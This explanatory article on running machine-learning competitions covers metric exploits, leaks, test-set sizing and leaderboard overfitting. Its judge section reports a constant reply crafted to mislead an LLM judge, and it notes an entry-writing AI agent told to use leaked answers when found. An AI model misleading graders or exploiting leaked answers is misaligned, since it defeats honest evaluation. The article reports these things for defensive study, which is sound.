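Liu and colleagues reject the word "hacking" for rescaling. They regard the effect of rescaling as a property of distances that combine size and direction, and think direction is the better thing to measure. The measured size of a gene's effect depends on how well the laboratory tool turns the gene down, on measurement noise and on data processing. When they processed the competition's raw counts in two common ways, the effects pointed in similar directions but differed substantially in size. Arc Institute likewise wrote that the behaviour "isn't a bug per se", and that teams still needed real biological signal to do well on DES.

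Others start from the competition's question of whether a model can replace an experiment. A biologist who treated the winner's predicted expression values as measurements would be badly misled. Arc Institute moved towards this view when it announced the next competition, conceding that a narrow scoring function encourages teams to optimise for the metric instead of the biology.

The disagreement is about what Arc wanted to measure, which a problem statement should settle. If Arc only wanted to know which genes go up and which go down, a cosine score would have measured that without any need to multiply predictions by a constant. If it wanted realistic expression values, the floor removed the only term that measured them. A rescaled prediction still contains information about the knockdown, and anyone can undo the scaling by dividing by the constant. Control cells near zero contain no such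 information, so the points Chu gained from them are an exploit in either case.

### The 2026 redesign

For 2026 the organisers made the task harder, as Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains. Teams had to predict knockdowns in six cell lines for which they received only untreated cells, three for the live leaderboard and three for the final test. *cell_eval2*, the official scoring package, averages six metrics. Each one is scaled so that 0 is the average response over the panel of 300 knockdowns and 1 is a replicate, meaning half of the real cells scored against the other half:

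$$s=\frac{\text{entry}-\text{mean response}}{\text{replicate}-\text{mean response}}$$

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, a participating team's report, give approximate raw values for both reference points, along with the final results:

| Metric | What it measures | Mean response (raw) | Replicate (raw) | Winner (scaled) |
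|---|---|---|---|---|
| pds | Whether the right knockdown is closest, by cosine | 0.500 | 0.955 | 0.831 |
| mse | Squared error of average expression, corrected for noise | 0.989 | 0.036 | 0.684 |
| nmae | Error in the size of change, for genes that really respond | 1.001 | 0.400 | 0.440 |
| fid | Whether responding genes move in the right direction | 0.513 | 0.813 | 0.191 |
| reach | How far down the entry's own gene ranking the directions stay right | 0.072 | 0.968 | 0.429 |
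| jac | Overlap between predicted and real sets of responding genes | 0.029 | 0.399 | 0.064 |

The discrimination score now uses cosine, so multiplying predictions by a constant no longer changes it. The grader compares predictions with real control cells, which closes the loophole that Chu found. Every team submits 400 cells per knockdown. LaPierre found in 2025 that real cells scored against other real cells reached only 39% on DES, so a perfect experiment would have received less than a third of the points for that metric under the 2025 formula. Scaling to a replicate fixes this too.

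Entries can now score below zero, and 540 of the 1,458 teams on the validation leaderboard did, so they did worse than the average response. But the organisers kept a floor on one metric, mse. If $\rho$ is the size of the predicted effect relative to the real one, and $\theta$ the angle between them, the raw error is roughly

$$1-2\rho\cos\theta+\rho^2,$$

and anything above 0.989 scores zero. With a cosine of 0.3, a prediction of exactly the right size has an error of 1.4 and scores zero. Shrinking it to 0.3 of the right size brings the error down to 0.91, which scores 0.08. A team must therefore predict cautious sizes to get any credit, and until it crosses the threshold the score gives no sign of whether it is getting closer.

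This happened to Wang and colleagues, who used AI agents to develop their entry over 34 days. Every early entry scored zero on mse, and the agents treated this as normal, since a constant term cannot favour one candidate over another. On the fifth day, the researcher in charge noticed the zeros and asked for a lower error. The agents then began tracking the raw error behind the metric, and four days later they made the largest gain of the campaign, from about 0.134 to 0.179. A floor can therefore mislead entrants who are not trying to exploit the metric. Organisers who want a floor can avoid much of the harm by publishing the raw value next to the scaled one.

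The sequencing company Illumina won the final test with a score of 0.4399. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, scored 0.3348, and X-team, from the drug-discovery company Xaira, scored 0.3263. Illumina (2026) credits its Billion Cell Atlas, but the rules allowed any data, so nobody can tell from the scores whether its method was also better. According to Arc's analysis, reported in *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech, two entries that predict the same average expression can differ by 0.004 because they generate individual cells differently. Only about 0.002 separated third place from fourth.

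Even with six metrics, the leading entries had weaknesses. A real knockdown in the validation cell lines typically changed 22 to 44 genes, while Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500, which helps explain its jac score of 0.064. The final score is an average, so strong results on pds and mse outweighed this low score.

### Null entries to score before launch

In both years, participants found problems that organisers could have looked for by submitting entries with little or no skill. These null entries take little work to produce and belong in the rehearsal before a competition opens. The last row below is a positive control, which checks the top of the scale.

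| Entry | How to make it | What should happen | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Give the same answer for every case | Scores no better than the baseline | 95% accuracy for a filter that never flags a rare bird |
| Random | Draw answers at random from the training answers | Scores at chance level | Points for noise |
| Average | Predict the mean of the training answers | Scores at the bottom of the useful range | A metric, such as MAE in 2025, on which few entries beat the average |
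| Rescaled | Take a prediction of the right overall size and multiply it by 2, 10 and 100 | Score stays level or falls | The rise in PDS |
| Transformed | Take logarithms, change units, or alter any extra data that teams supply | Format check stops it, or the score falls | Mixed formats and control cells near zero |
| Side information only | Predict from file names, counts or other descriptions of the cases | Scores near the baseline | Leaks such as the cell counts in the 2025 data |
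| Replicate | Score one half of the real measurements against the other | Scores at the top of the scale | The 39% ceiling on DES |

The side-information row comes from Chu's earlier entry. For each knockdown in the validation set, the team copied cells from the training knockdown with the most similar number of cells and amount of RNA per cell, both of which the organisers had published. This scored 0.058 without any model of what the genes do.

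Organisers should also test the tricks in combination, because random data became competitive in 2025 only after a transformation. They should check each term separately, in raw and scaled form, because a total can look sensible even when one of its terms is zero for everybody.

A metric can be sound even if a null entry scores well. In the bird competition, if a third of all sightings are house sparrows, an entry that always answers "house sparrow" will score about 33%. That score reflects how common the species is, and the organisers need only publish it so that readers can judge the other scores. The metric needs changing when a null entry approaches the scores that the organisers expect from good systems, or when making a prediction less useful raises its score.

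### Language models as judges

Some tasks, such as summarising a text, have no single right answer to compare with. Pavão lists human evaluation and evaluation by another machine-learning model as alternatives, and many benchmarks now have a language model grade the answers. The judge then serves as the metric, so organisers need to test it in the same way.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked models to choose the better of two similar answers and then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in 24%. They also padded answers by adding reworded copies of list items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. GPT-4 still agreed with human voters about as often as the voters agreed with one another, so a judge can agree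 well with people on average and still have a bias that entrants can exploit.

A null entry can exploit such a judge too. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues answered every question with the same reply, written to mislead the judge. It achieved a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares each answer with a reference model's. Developers have since replaced all of these judges, and the biases already varied widely between models in 2023, so organisers cannot assume that published figures apply to the judge they have chosen.

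To check their own judge, organisers need people to grade a random sample of answers from several entries, with at least two people grading each answer. They can then compare the judge's agreement with people to the agreement between the people themselves. Raw agreement has the same defect as accuracy on unbalanced classes. If people accept 90% of the summaries, a judge that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

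$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. For the judge that accepts everything, both are 0.9 and kappa is 0.

Organisers should also compare the judge's scores with human scores separately for each entry. A judge that overrates every entry equally does not change the ranking, but one that overrates entry B by 3 points relative to entry A would reverse a 2-point lead for A. The remaining tests are to swap the order of answers, lengthen them without adding content, and submit both a constant reply and a reply that contains instructions to the judge. Organisers should fix the judge's version and prompt before the competition opens, since a change in either can change the scores of entries already submitted.

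## Trial runs and the size of the test set

Before announcing a competition, organisers should run all of it themselves, from the starter kit to the final ranking. Escalante and colleagues advise a beta test with volunteers, who are then barred from competing, and if possible a scaled-down dry run. Entrants usually accept early corrections, but a late one can invalidate months of their work. Trial runs also give organisers the figures they need to decide how many test cases to collect.

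### Baselines and mock entries

The organisers first submit baselines of different strength through the real scoring server, as entrants will. If a simple method and a sophisticated one score almost the same, the task is probably too easy, too hard or too noisy to rank teams. Escalante and colleagues distinguish a dataset's intrinsic difficulty (how far the best model falls short of a perfect score) from its modelling difficulty (the gap between the best and worst models). Datasets with low intrinsic and high modelling difficulty separate teams best. Organisers can find such datasets by holding an "inverted competition" among themselves, in which they submit datasets and keep the baselines fixed.

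*How to Host a Data Competition* (Anderson-Cook, Myers and colleagues, 2019) describes the trial runs for a 2018 contest on finding radioactive material with a detector driven along city streets. The first batch of simulated drives looked very alike because the simulator covered only one street. Teams would have learned to find a source on that street, while the organisers wanted a method for any American street, so Oak Ridge National Laboratory redesigned the simulator before the launch. The organisers then ran the best existing algorithm on a pool of drives ten times the size of the final data, and modelled how its success depended on speed, shielding and background radiation. They gave more weight to conditions that were hard for this algorithm but that experts thought an excellent one could handle, since cases that every entry gets right, or every entry gets wrong, do not help rank the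 entries.

The organisers also wrote mock entries with planted errors. One was right about everything except highly enriched uranium, and another put every source in slightly the wrong place. They scored these entries with a draft formula and adjusted its weights until the order matched the experts' priorities. Null entries only test whether useless answers score badly, so organisers can use mock entries like these to check whether the formula puts two good answers in the right order.

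Scoring a reference system helps readers interpret high scores. *NeurIPS 2024 ML4CFD Competition* (Yagoubi, Danan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest to replace slow simulations of airflow around wing sections with fast learned models. The simulator that had produced the correct answers scored 82.5%, because it was perfectly accurate by definition but earned none of the 17.5 points for speed. The winning entry had a higher combined score, 84.68%, though no entry could have been more accurate than the simulator.

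### What the space agency's baselines showed

*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a European Space Agency contest that shows how useful baselines are for judging a task's difficulty. A trojan is a weakness that an attacker plants in a model, which then behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. The organisers planted trojans in 45 models that forecast spacecraft measurements, and teams had to reconstruct the triggers. The score was the average error as a fraction of each trigger's range, so lower was better.

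The organisers had two baselines. An answer with every value set to zero scored 0.173, and their own method, which searched for a pattern that the model would repeat in its forecast, scored 0.150. Of the 217 teams, half beat the all-zero answer and 34% beat the stronger baseline. The winner scored 0.044.

Half of the teams therefore did no better than a blank answer, which shows that the task was hard. The 34% overstates how many teams found a good method of their own, because several reused a competitor's published notebook and only 14 teams improved on it. The stronger baseline covered less than a fifth of the gap between the blank answer's score and the winner's. Before the launch, the organisers knew that a method could recover part of the signal, but not how much more was possible. They published the baseline's code only after the first month to avoid steering the first entries.

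### A second scorer and broken files

Someone who has not seen the official scoring code should write a second version from the published definition of the metric. If the two versions disagree on any baseline, either the code has a bug or the definition is ambiguous. The wheat organisers found such a mismatch only after their contest.

In the airflow contest, participants questioned the definition of speed-up while the competition was running. The formula in the organisers' report divides the simulator's running time by "the inference time", the time a model takes to make its predictions. The scoring also counted the time needed to compute the errors, which Yagoubi and colleagues defend by arguing that industrial users have to spend that time too. The extra time made a large difference for fast models. The runner-up's makers reported a speed-up of 7,000, while the leaderboard listed it as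 319, although different hardware may explain part of the gap. A second scorer working from the formula would probably have raised the question before any team had built for speed.

The organisers should then submit files with every error they can think of, such as missing rows, repeated rows, unknown labels, empty cells and reordered rows. If an entrant in the bird competition answers only the 500 easiest of the 1,000 photographs and gets 490 right, the score should be 0.490, because the rules count a missing answer as wrong. Code that divides by the number of answers received would return 0.980 and put the entry first. In the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, such a test could have exposed the mixed-format trick before teams found it.

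### Looking for leaks

A leak is information in the competition's files that gives away answers and would not be available in real use. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from more than a decade of Kaggle contests. In one, organisers hid artificial signals in real radio-telescope recordings and asked teams to find them. The organisers matched the average and spread of the two kinds of data, but stored the artificial signals at a lower numerical precision. The tiny rounding differences were enough to tell the classes apart.

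| Contest | What gave answers away | A check before release |
|---|---|---|
| SETI Breakthrough Listen (radio signals) | File timestamps, because the organisers had processed one class after the other | Predict the answers from file metadata alone |
| The same contest | Rounding differences between artificial and real signals | Predict the answers from each file's mean and spread |
| TalkingData (advertising fraud) | Row order, because positive cases came last among events with the same timestamp | Predict the answers from row position |
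| Predict AI Model Runtime | Two subsets shuffled with the same random seed | Apply the order of one subset to another |
| LANL Earthquake Prediction | A research paper with summary statistics and a graph of the test data | Search papers and the web for the data |

In the earthquake contest, a few teams found the paper and used it to their advantage instead of sharing it, although Sculley and colleagues argue that with thousands of teams looking, somebody soon finds a leak and shares it.

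Duplicates are another common leak. In a forecasting contest, the period that teams must predict in one series may be a copy of part of another series' training data. *tsdataleaks* (2024) describes a software package that looks for such copies before the data are released. Entrants have begun to automate their own searches. *Spatial Atlas* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes competition entries. Before it trains anything, its instructions tell it to compare identifiers in the training and test data, look for rows with identical contents, check the time order, and look for identical media files. If more than half of the rows match, it is supposed to use the known answers. Its developers have not measured how often the checks find a leak, but organisers can run them before entrants do.

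Cases can also be related without being identical. In Pavão's example of microscope images of cells from several patients, a random split puts images from the same patient in both the training and test sets, and a model can score well by recognising the patient. If the system is meant for new patients, all the images from one patient should therefore go into the same set. In the bird scheme, next year's photographs will come largely from the same contributors, so having a contributor in both sets reflects real use, but splitting photographs of the same sighting between the sets would be a leak.

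The radiation contest's organisers assumed that competitors would exploit anything the files revealed. They shuffled the order of the test files and mixed the public and private cases together. They also gave the source types unequal numbers of runs so that teams could not work out answers by assuming a balanced design.

Some leaks get through anyway, and the remedy then depends on whether the organisers can do without the affected cases. *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (2020), the organisers' report on an energy-forecasting contest, describes a leak that they could remove. They had meant to use publicly available data only for the public leaderboard, but competitors found data online for one more site. Towards the end, the organisers moved that site to the public leaderboard and removed its effect from the final scoring. They could do this because the rest of the private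 set was still enough to determine the winner.

### Outsiders and a warm-up phase

Organisers cannot judge whether their own instructions are clear, so they should give the starter kit to a few outsiders, without further help, and time how long they take to make a valid submission. Escalante and colleagues want the kit to reproduce the conditions on the competition platform, so the outsiders should also compare their local score with the server's. The trial catches missing files, undocumented software versions and scoring code that behaves differently on the server.

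A warm-up phase does the same with more people. Yagoubi and colleagues gave participants five weeks to make first submissions and comment, then adjusted the competition before a ten-week development phase. The definition of speed-up still remained in dispute, so a warm-up does not replace the earlier checks. The organisers of a NeurIPS 2026 competition on neural interfaces, which decode brain and muscle signals, scheduled a warm-up for July and a sealed final phase for August. Organisers should keep the final test cases out of the warm-up, because otherwise any leak that teams find will also help them in the final phase.

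### From pilot data to a number of test cases

The neural-interfaces organisers also published a rule for choosing the size of the hidden test set, on the competition's *Leaderboard* page:

$$\frac{1.96\,\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\le\nu$$

Here $\nu$ is the smallest meaningful difference, $n$ is the number of independent test cases and $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation across cases in the pilot data. The left side is the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, so the rule keeps the margin of error to at most $\nu$.

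When the aim is to compare two entries, $\hat\sigma$ should be the standard deviation of the difference between them on each case. Suppose that in the bird rehearsal two strong baselines disagree as entries A and B later will, so that one alone is right on 6% of images and the other alone on 4%. The difference is 1 on the first group, −1 on the second and 0 on all other images. Its average is 0.02 and its variance is $0.06+0.04-0.02^2=0.0996$, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.316. For a margin of 1 percentage point,

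$$n\ge\left(\frac{1.96\times0.316}{0.01}\right)^2\approx3{,}830.$$

The planned 1,000 images would give a margin of about 2 points, twice the smallest meaningful difference.

Even 3,830 images will often miss a gap that matters. If the true gap is exactly 1 point, the measured gap will be below 1 point about half of the time, and the interval will then include zero. The power, which is the probability of detecting a real gap of that size, is therefore only 50%. For 80% power, organisers add 0.84 to the 1.96, because 80% of a normal distribution lies below 0.84 standard deviations above its mean:

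$$n\ge\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\times0.316}{0.01}\right)^2\approx7{,}800.$$

With 1,000 images, the power to detect a 1-point gap is about 17%, and a 2-point gap would go undetected almost half the time.

These numbers depend mostly on how often the two systems disagree. The table keeps the 2-point gap between the baselines and varies the disagreement:

| Images on which only one system is right | Images for a 1-point margin | Images for 80% power at 1 point |
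|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,900 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 3,830 | 7,800 |
| 20% | 7,670 | 15,700 |

Finalists that build on the same pretrained model tend to agree more often than two unrelated baselines do, so a pilot that compares such baselines may overestimate the number of test examples needed. Basing the calculation on the two strongest pilot systems is sensible, because a weak baseline disagrees with a strong one far more often than two finalists would.

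### Why Guyon's rule gives a smaller number

Pavão recommends an older rule that Isabelle Guyon and others proposed in 1998, as do Escalante and colleagues. Under this rule, the number of test cases should be 100 divided by the error rate of the best classifier. Entry A is wrong on 14% of the images, so the rule gives about 710, and the bird organisers would conclude that 1,000 is more than enough.

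The rule concerns the precision of a single error rate. If a classifier has error rate $p$, the standard error of its measured rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is roughly a tenth of $p$ when $n=100/p$. For entry A, the standard error is 1.3 points. The calculation doesn't depend on how close the runner-up is or how often the two entries disagree. On 710 images, the margin of error on the gap between A and B would be about 2.3 points, which is larger than the gap.

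Pavão also gives Guyon's newer formula, which works for any metric that averages a loss over cases. Writing $\mu$ for the average loss, $\sigma$ for its standard deviation, $k$ for the number of standard errors that the organiser wants to allow for and $d$ for the number of reliable digits, it is

$$n=\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}\,k^2\,10^{2d}.$$

With one digit and one standard error, it gives about 610 images for entry A. Each further digit requires 100 times as many cases. The top entries on a leaderboard often differ only in the third or fourth digit, so few organisers could build a test set large enough to distinguish them.

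### Small test sets in practice

Pavão used data from the AutoDL contest to measure how test-set size affects the stability of rankings. For each dataset and each size, Pavão drew 5,000 random test sets, ranked the submitted models on each and calculated how well the rankings agreed. Below 1,000 cases the rankings were unstable. On most datasets they became almost perfectly stable at around 10,000, but Pavão expects that contests with more or closer entries may need more. This fits the calculation for the bird competition, which gave several thousand images as the number needed to separate two entries 1 point apart.

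Test sets can also be much smaller than they look, because $n$ in the sizing rule counts independent cases. The trojan contest ranked teams on 30 triggers. Kotowski and colleagues treated each of the 75 time steps in each of the 3 channels of each trigger as a data point, which gave 6,750. They report significant differences among the top five teams and none among those in places 6 to 12. But a team that misjudges the shape of a trigger will be wrong at many neighbouring time steps, so the real number of independent cases is much closer to 30 than to 6,750. A correct analysis would be more cautious, so it would still find no significant differences among places 6 to 12, but the order of the top five is less certain than the organisers suggest.

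The sample proposal that Escalante and colleagues reprint has a similar problem. It is for a 2022 contest in which systems learned to classify new kinds of images from a few examples, and it reports a baseline accuracy of 0.38 ± 0.02 over 1,000 small test tasks. The tasks all came from ten datasets, on which the baseline's accuracy ranged from 0.17 to 0.72. For estimating how well the method would do on a new dataset, there are only ten independent cases, and the same formula gives a margin of about 0.12. The organisers planned to add test tasks if they had enough computing power, which would have narrowed the published margin without providing more evidence about performance on new datasets. Pavão found the same pattern in two earlier contests, where redrawing the datasets changed the ranks more than redrawing the cases within them.

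### When there is not enough data

Labels are often expensive, and some populations are small. The neural-interfaces organisers say on the *Leaderboard* page that if a dataset cannot reach the target size, they will accept wider intervals and report ties. Their public table flags neighbouring entries whose difference could be zero. In the 2022 proposal, the organisers calculated intervals but ruled out using them to declare ties, and gave the prize to whichever team had submitted first. An older contest, on selecting useful features from data, gave a team a point only when a significance test with a 5% risk of error showed it was better than its opponent. If the test could not separate two teams, the one that had used fewer features won, because the organisers wanted to reward using fewer features.

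Organisers can also choose more informative cases. Anderson-Cook and colleagues concentrated theirs in the middle range of difficulty, where a good algorithm might succeed and a weaker one fail. If the bird organisers chose 1,000 images on which strong systems disagree twice as often as on random images, and A kept the same share of the disagreements, A would be right alone on 120 and B alone on 80. This would separate the two about as well as 2,000 random images. But the organisers could no longer use the gap, now 4 points, to estimate how many corrections the better system would save, because the images were not chosen to represent the scheme's sightings. A contest that aims to identify the better method can do without that estimate, but the bird scheme needs it and so needs the random sample.

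If the scheme can label only 1,000 images, it should announce before the competition opens that a lead of less than about 2 points will probably end in a shared prize. The alternative is to label 7,800 images, roughly a sixth of the sightings it receives in a year.

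## Hidden test data, re-runs and outside validation

Teams that keep adjusting their entries to public scores can fit the particular cases in the public set, which researchers call adaptive overfitting. Leak checks before the launch cannot prevent it, because the scores themselves reveal information about the answers.

### Fitting answers that nobody has seen

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no model or training data. Suppose the public set has 1,000 cases with yes-or-no answers. An attacker submits random answers, which score close to 0.5 but rarely exactly 0.5. If the score is below 0.5, the attacker reverses every answer, which raises the score above 0.5. After many submissions, the attacker takes a majority vote of the resulting answers for each case.

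With $n$ cases, the score of random answers has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$. After the reversals, the average submission scores about $0.5+0.4/\sqrt n$, or 0.513 for 1,000 cases. Each vote is therefore slightly better than a coin toss, and a majority of $k$ votes is right with a probability of about

$$\Phi\left(0.8\sqrt{k/n}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$.

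| Submissions | Expected score on 1,000 public cases | Expected score on private cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 460 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, Zheng (2015) simulated this attack on 1,000 labels, and the score rose from 0.5 to 0.8 within 1,000 submissions.

Teams more often overfit by choosing, from many similar entries, the one that scored best by luck. *Towards impactful challenges* describes a case from HiggsML, a contest on detecting the Higgs boson. A participant named Lubozs set up an automatic job that submitted slightly altered entries five times a day, the most the platform allowed. Lubozs finished first on the public leaderboard but seventh on the private one. The organisers learned of the method when a web search led them to Lubozs's blog.

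The same thing can happen in the bird competition. Suppose a team has 20 equally accurate variants of one system, and for any two of them, exactly one is right on 4% of images. On 1,000 images, the best-scoring variant will on average score about 0.8 points above its true accuracy. This excess is due to chance, but it is close to the smallest meaningful difference of 1 point.

### Defences and their costs

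Submission limits slow the attack without stopping it. Five submissions a day over the three months of the wheat contest would be 460, enough to reach 0.71 in the table. A limit strict enough to be effective also deprives honest teams of feedback. Teams can also evade a limit by registering several accounts. Bruintjes, Lengyel and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors*, report signs of this in their contests on training vision models with little data, but they could not prove it, so they took no action.

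Organisers can also round the scores. Kaggle typically rounded to five decimal places when Blum and Hardt wrote their paper, but they proved that the attack still works if the rounding step is smaller than about $1/\sqrt n$. For 1,000 images that step is 0.032. Rounding this coarsely would protect the leaderboard, but entries A and B would both appear as 0.854, hiding the gap between them.

Showing only ranks does not solve the problem either. Zheng describes an attacker with two accounts. The first submits random answers and the second submits the same answers with one changed, so their order on the leaderboard shows which answer is right. The attacker then changes another answer, submits from the trailing account and sees whether it overtakes the other. Repeating this for every case recovers all the answers.

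The best protection is a private set that the organisers score once, after the deadline. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the attackers learned only about the 4,000 public labels, and their final entry did no better than chance on the other 8,000. But a private set uses up labelled cases. If the bird organisers split their 1,000 images in half, the margin of error on the gap between A and B would grow from about 2 points to 2.8, so they would do better to collect separate images for the public leaderboard.

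A private test set does not reduce the risk that the winner of a large competition was just lucky, which Pavão calls "organizer overfitting". Pavão suggests admitting to the final only teams that beat the organisers' baselines in the public phase. A stricter cut-off might work better, but Pavão notes that the best number of finalists is hard to determine.

The neural-interfaces organisers announced a weaker arrangement on their *Leaderboard* page. During the final phase, the server would immediately score every upload on the sealed test set, up to five per team per day for a month, and the best of a team's last five uploads would count. They say this discourages a "lottery search", but a team could resubmit its highest-scoring upload at the end.

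### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own defence limits how often a team learns anything. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works as follows when higher scores are better:

1. The organisers choose a step size $\eta$, for example 0.01.
2. A team submits an entry, and the server computes its accuracy on the public set without showing it.
3. If this accuracy beats the team's displayed score by more than $\eta$, the server displays the new accuracy, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
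4. Otherwise the server displays the old score again.

If a team with a displayed score of 0.84 submitted an entry that scored 0.848, it would still see 0.84, but if its next entry scored 0.86, it would see 0.86.

The guarantee is that, with high probability, the displayed score stays close to the true accuracy of the team's best entry so far, whatever strategy the team follows. With a suitable step size, the error after $k$ submissions is at most of the order of

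$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack's error grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ submissions on $n$ test cases. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions on 1,000 cases multiplies this by 10 but raises the Ladder's bound by only 12%. The bound grows slowly because a score between 0 and 1 can rise by 0.01 at most 100 times. Most submissions therefore produce no new number, and an attacker has little to combine.

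Ignoring constants and logarithms, Zheng calculates that the Ladder needs about 1,000 public cases to guarantee a precision of 0.1 and about a million to guarantee 0.01. At the bird competition's scale, it could guarantee only a precision too coarse to separate any serious entries. Zheng also proves a version of the bound for teams with several accounts, in which the error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts. Against a team that opened a new account for every submission, the Ladder would protect no better than an ordinary leaderboard.

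Blum and Hardt also offer a version without a fixed step size, which displays a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than $s/\sqrt n$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences between the two entries. For entries that differ as A and B do, the threshold is 1 point. Zheng broke this version by starting with half the answers "yes" and half "no", then swapping one "yes" with one "no" in each submission. When a swap makes both answers right, the score on 1,000 cases rises by 0.002. The two entries are almost identical, so the threshold is only 0.0014 and the new score is displayed. The attacker can therefore find right answers two at a time.

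Blum and Hardt applied this second version of the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. In the top ten of the private leaderboard, only the sixth and eighth entries swapped places. That contest had little overfitting, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm when nobody is attacking the leaderboard.

### How often overfitting happens

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cites Kaggle competitions as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) checked this claim on 120 Kaggle classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle scored every submission on both the public and the private set but showed teams only the public score, so the gap between the two scores measures how far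 entries had adapted to the public cases.

Roelofs and colleagues studied the 34 competitions scored by accuracy in most detail. In 29 of them, the average gap between public and private scores over all submissions was within about 2 points, and public scores were too low about as often as too high. The other five had obvious defects. One had not split its cases at random, another had about 4,000 cases from only seven people, and the remaining three had a public or private set of between 90 and 209 cases. In the four contests with the most submissions (up to 35,247 each), public and private scores rose together. Among the top 10% of entries, the gap reached about 1 point in two of the four, and the public score was too high in only one of those two. They suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

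A stricter test measured how often a random split of the same cases would produce gaps as large as the observed ones. Large gaps were more common than chance would explain, especially among the top entries, and least common among teams' first submissions. Adaptation would produce this pattern, but the effect was small and may be partly due to similar models making the same errors.

Several explanations exist for why test set reuse does so much less damage in practice than in the attack. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points out that competing models make many of the same mistakes, so a thousand submissions give far fewer than a thousand independent chances to be lucky. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) finds that tasks with more classes are harder to overfit. Blum and Hardt note that a researcher who only checks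 whether a new entry scores well above the old one is in effect following the Ladder. The evidence on automatic tuning against a validation set is less reassuring, since *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) finds some overfitting in about 40% of searches.

Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of test data makes results more reliable. Their data aren't enough to tell, because Kaggle limited submissions and decided prizes on a private test set, so teams had little reason to overfit. Also, a 1-point effect is small only when the entries' scores are far apart, and in the wheat contest they were close.

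### When developers choose which scores to publish

Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one, had no private test set. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the operators let a few companies test several variants of a model privately and publish the score of only one. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

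To measure how much a company gains by publishing only its best-scoring variant, they submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If these are 95% intervals, a company that submitted 27 identical copies and published the best would gain about 20 points on average by luck alone. Real variants differ in quality, so the gain from choosing among them is larger, but it is unclear by how much. The paper estimates about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

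Private testing also gives companies data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. They mainly recommend that the operators publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. A competition organiser can do something similar by reporting how many entries each finalist submitted.

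Teams can also prepare for known tasks. *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (Saroufim, Perlitz et al., 2025) describes a contest that scored language models first on public tasks and then on unseen ones. The top models had significantly overfitted the public benchmarks. This is consistent with the Kaggle results, because a Kaggle private set usually contains more cases of the same kind as the public set, whereas this contest's second stage had different tasks.

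Contamination means that a model has trained on the test cases or on close copies of them. Language models are trained on huge collections of web pages, so outsiders cannot tell which test questions were included. Moritz Hardt, who worked on both the Ladder and the Kaggle study, compares a contaminated model to a student who has prepared more for an exam than a better classmate. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing so that all are equally prepared, which requires access to every model for further training. It is simpler for competition organisers to collect the test cases late. If the bird scheme uses only photographs that people take after the opening date, no permitted pretrained model can have seen them.

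### Re-running the winners

If teams upload only predictions, organisers can confirm the score but cannot tell how the teams produced the predictions. Running an uploaded program does not show how the team trained it, and an entry that contains stolen answers would pass both checks. Kaggle disqualified the winner of a pet adoption prediction contest for fraudulently obtaining and obscuring test data, according to Vice's *Kaggle data science community rocked by pet adoption contest cheating scandal*. Retraining a system from its declared data is more likely to expose such an entry, because the stolen answers should not be in that data.

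*Towards impactful challenges* advises organisers to reproduce the winners' training but warns that this is hard, because a final model often results from many iterations. Organisers can usually demand the training code only from teams that claim a prize, and they need to state this requirement in the rules.

The neural-interfaces organisers planned such an audit. According to their *Start-kit & baselines* page, teams upload predictions along with their settings and an identifier for the exact version of their code. After the deadline, the organisers retrain the top three entries in each track from those settings and score the resulting models on the sealed test set. An entry stays on the leaderboard only if its new score is within ±2σ of the submitted one.

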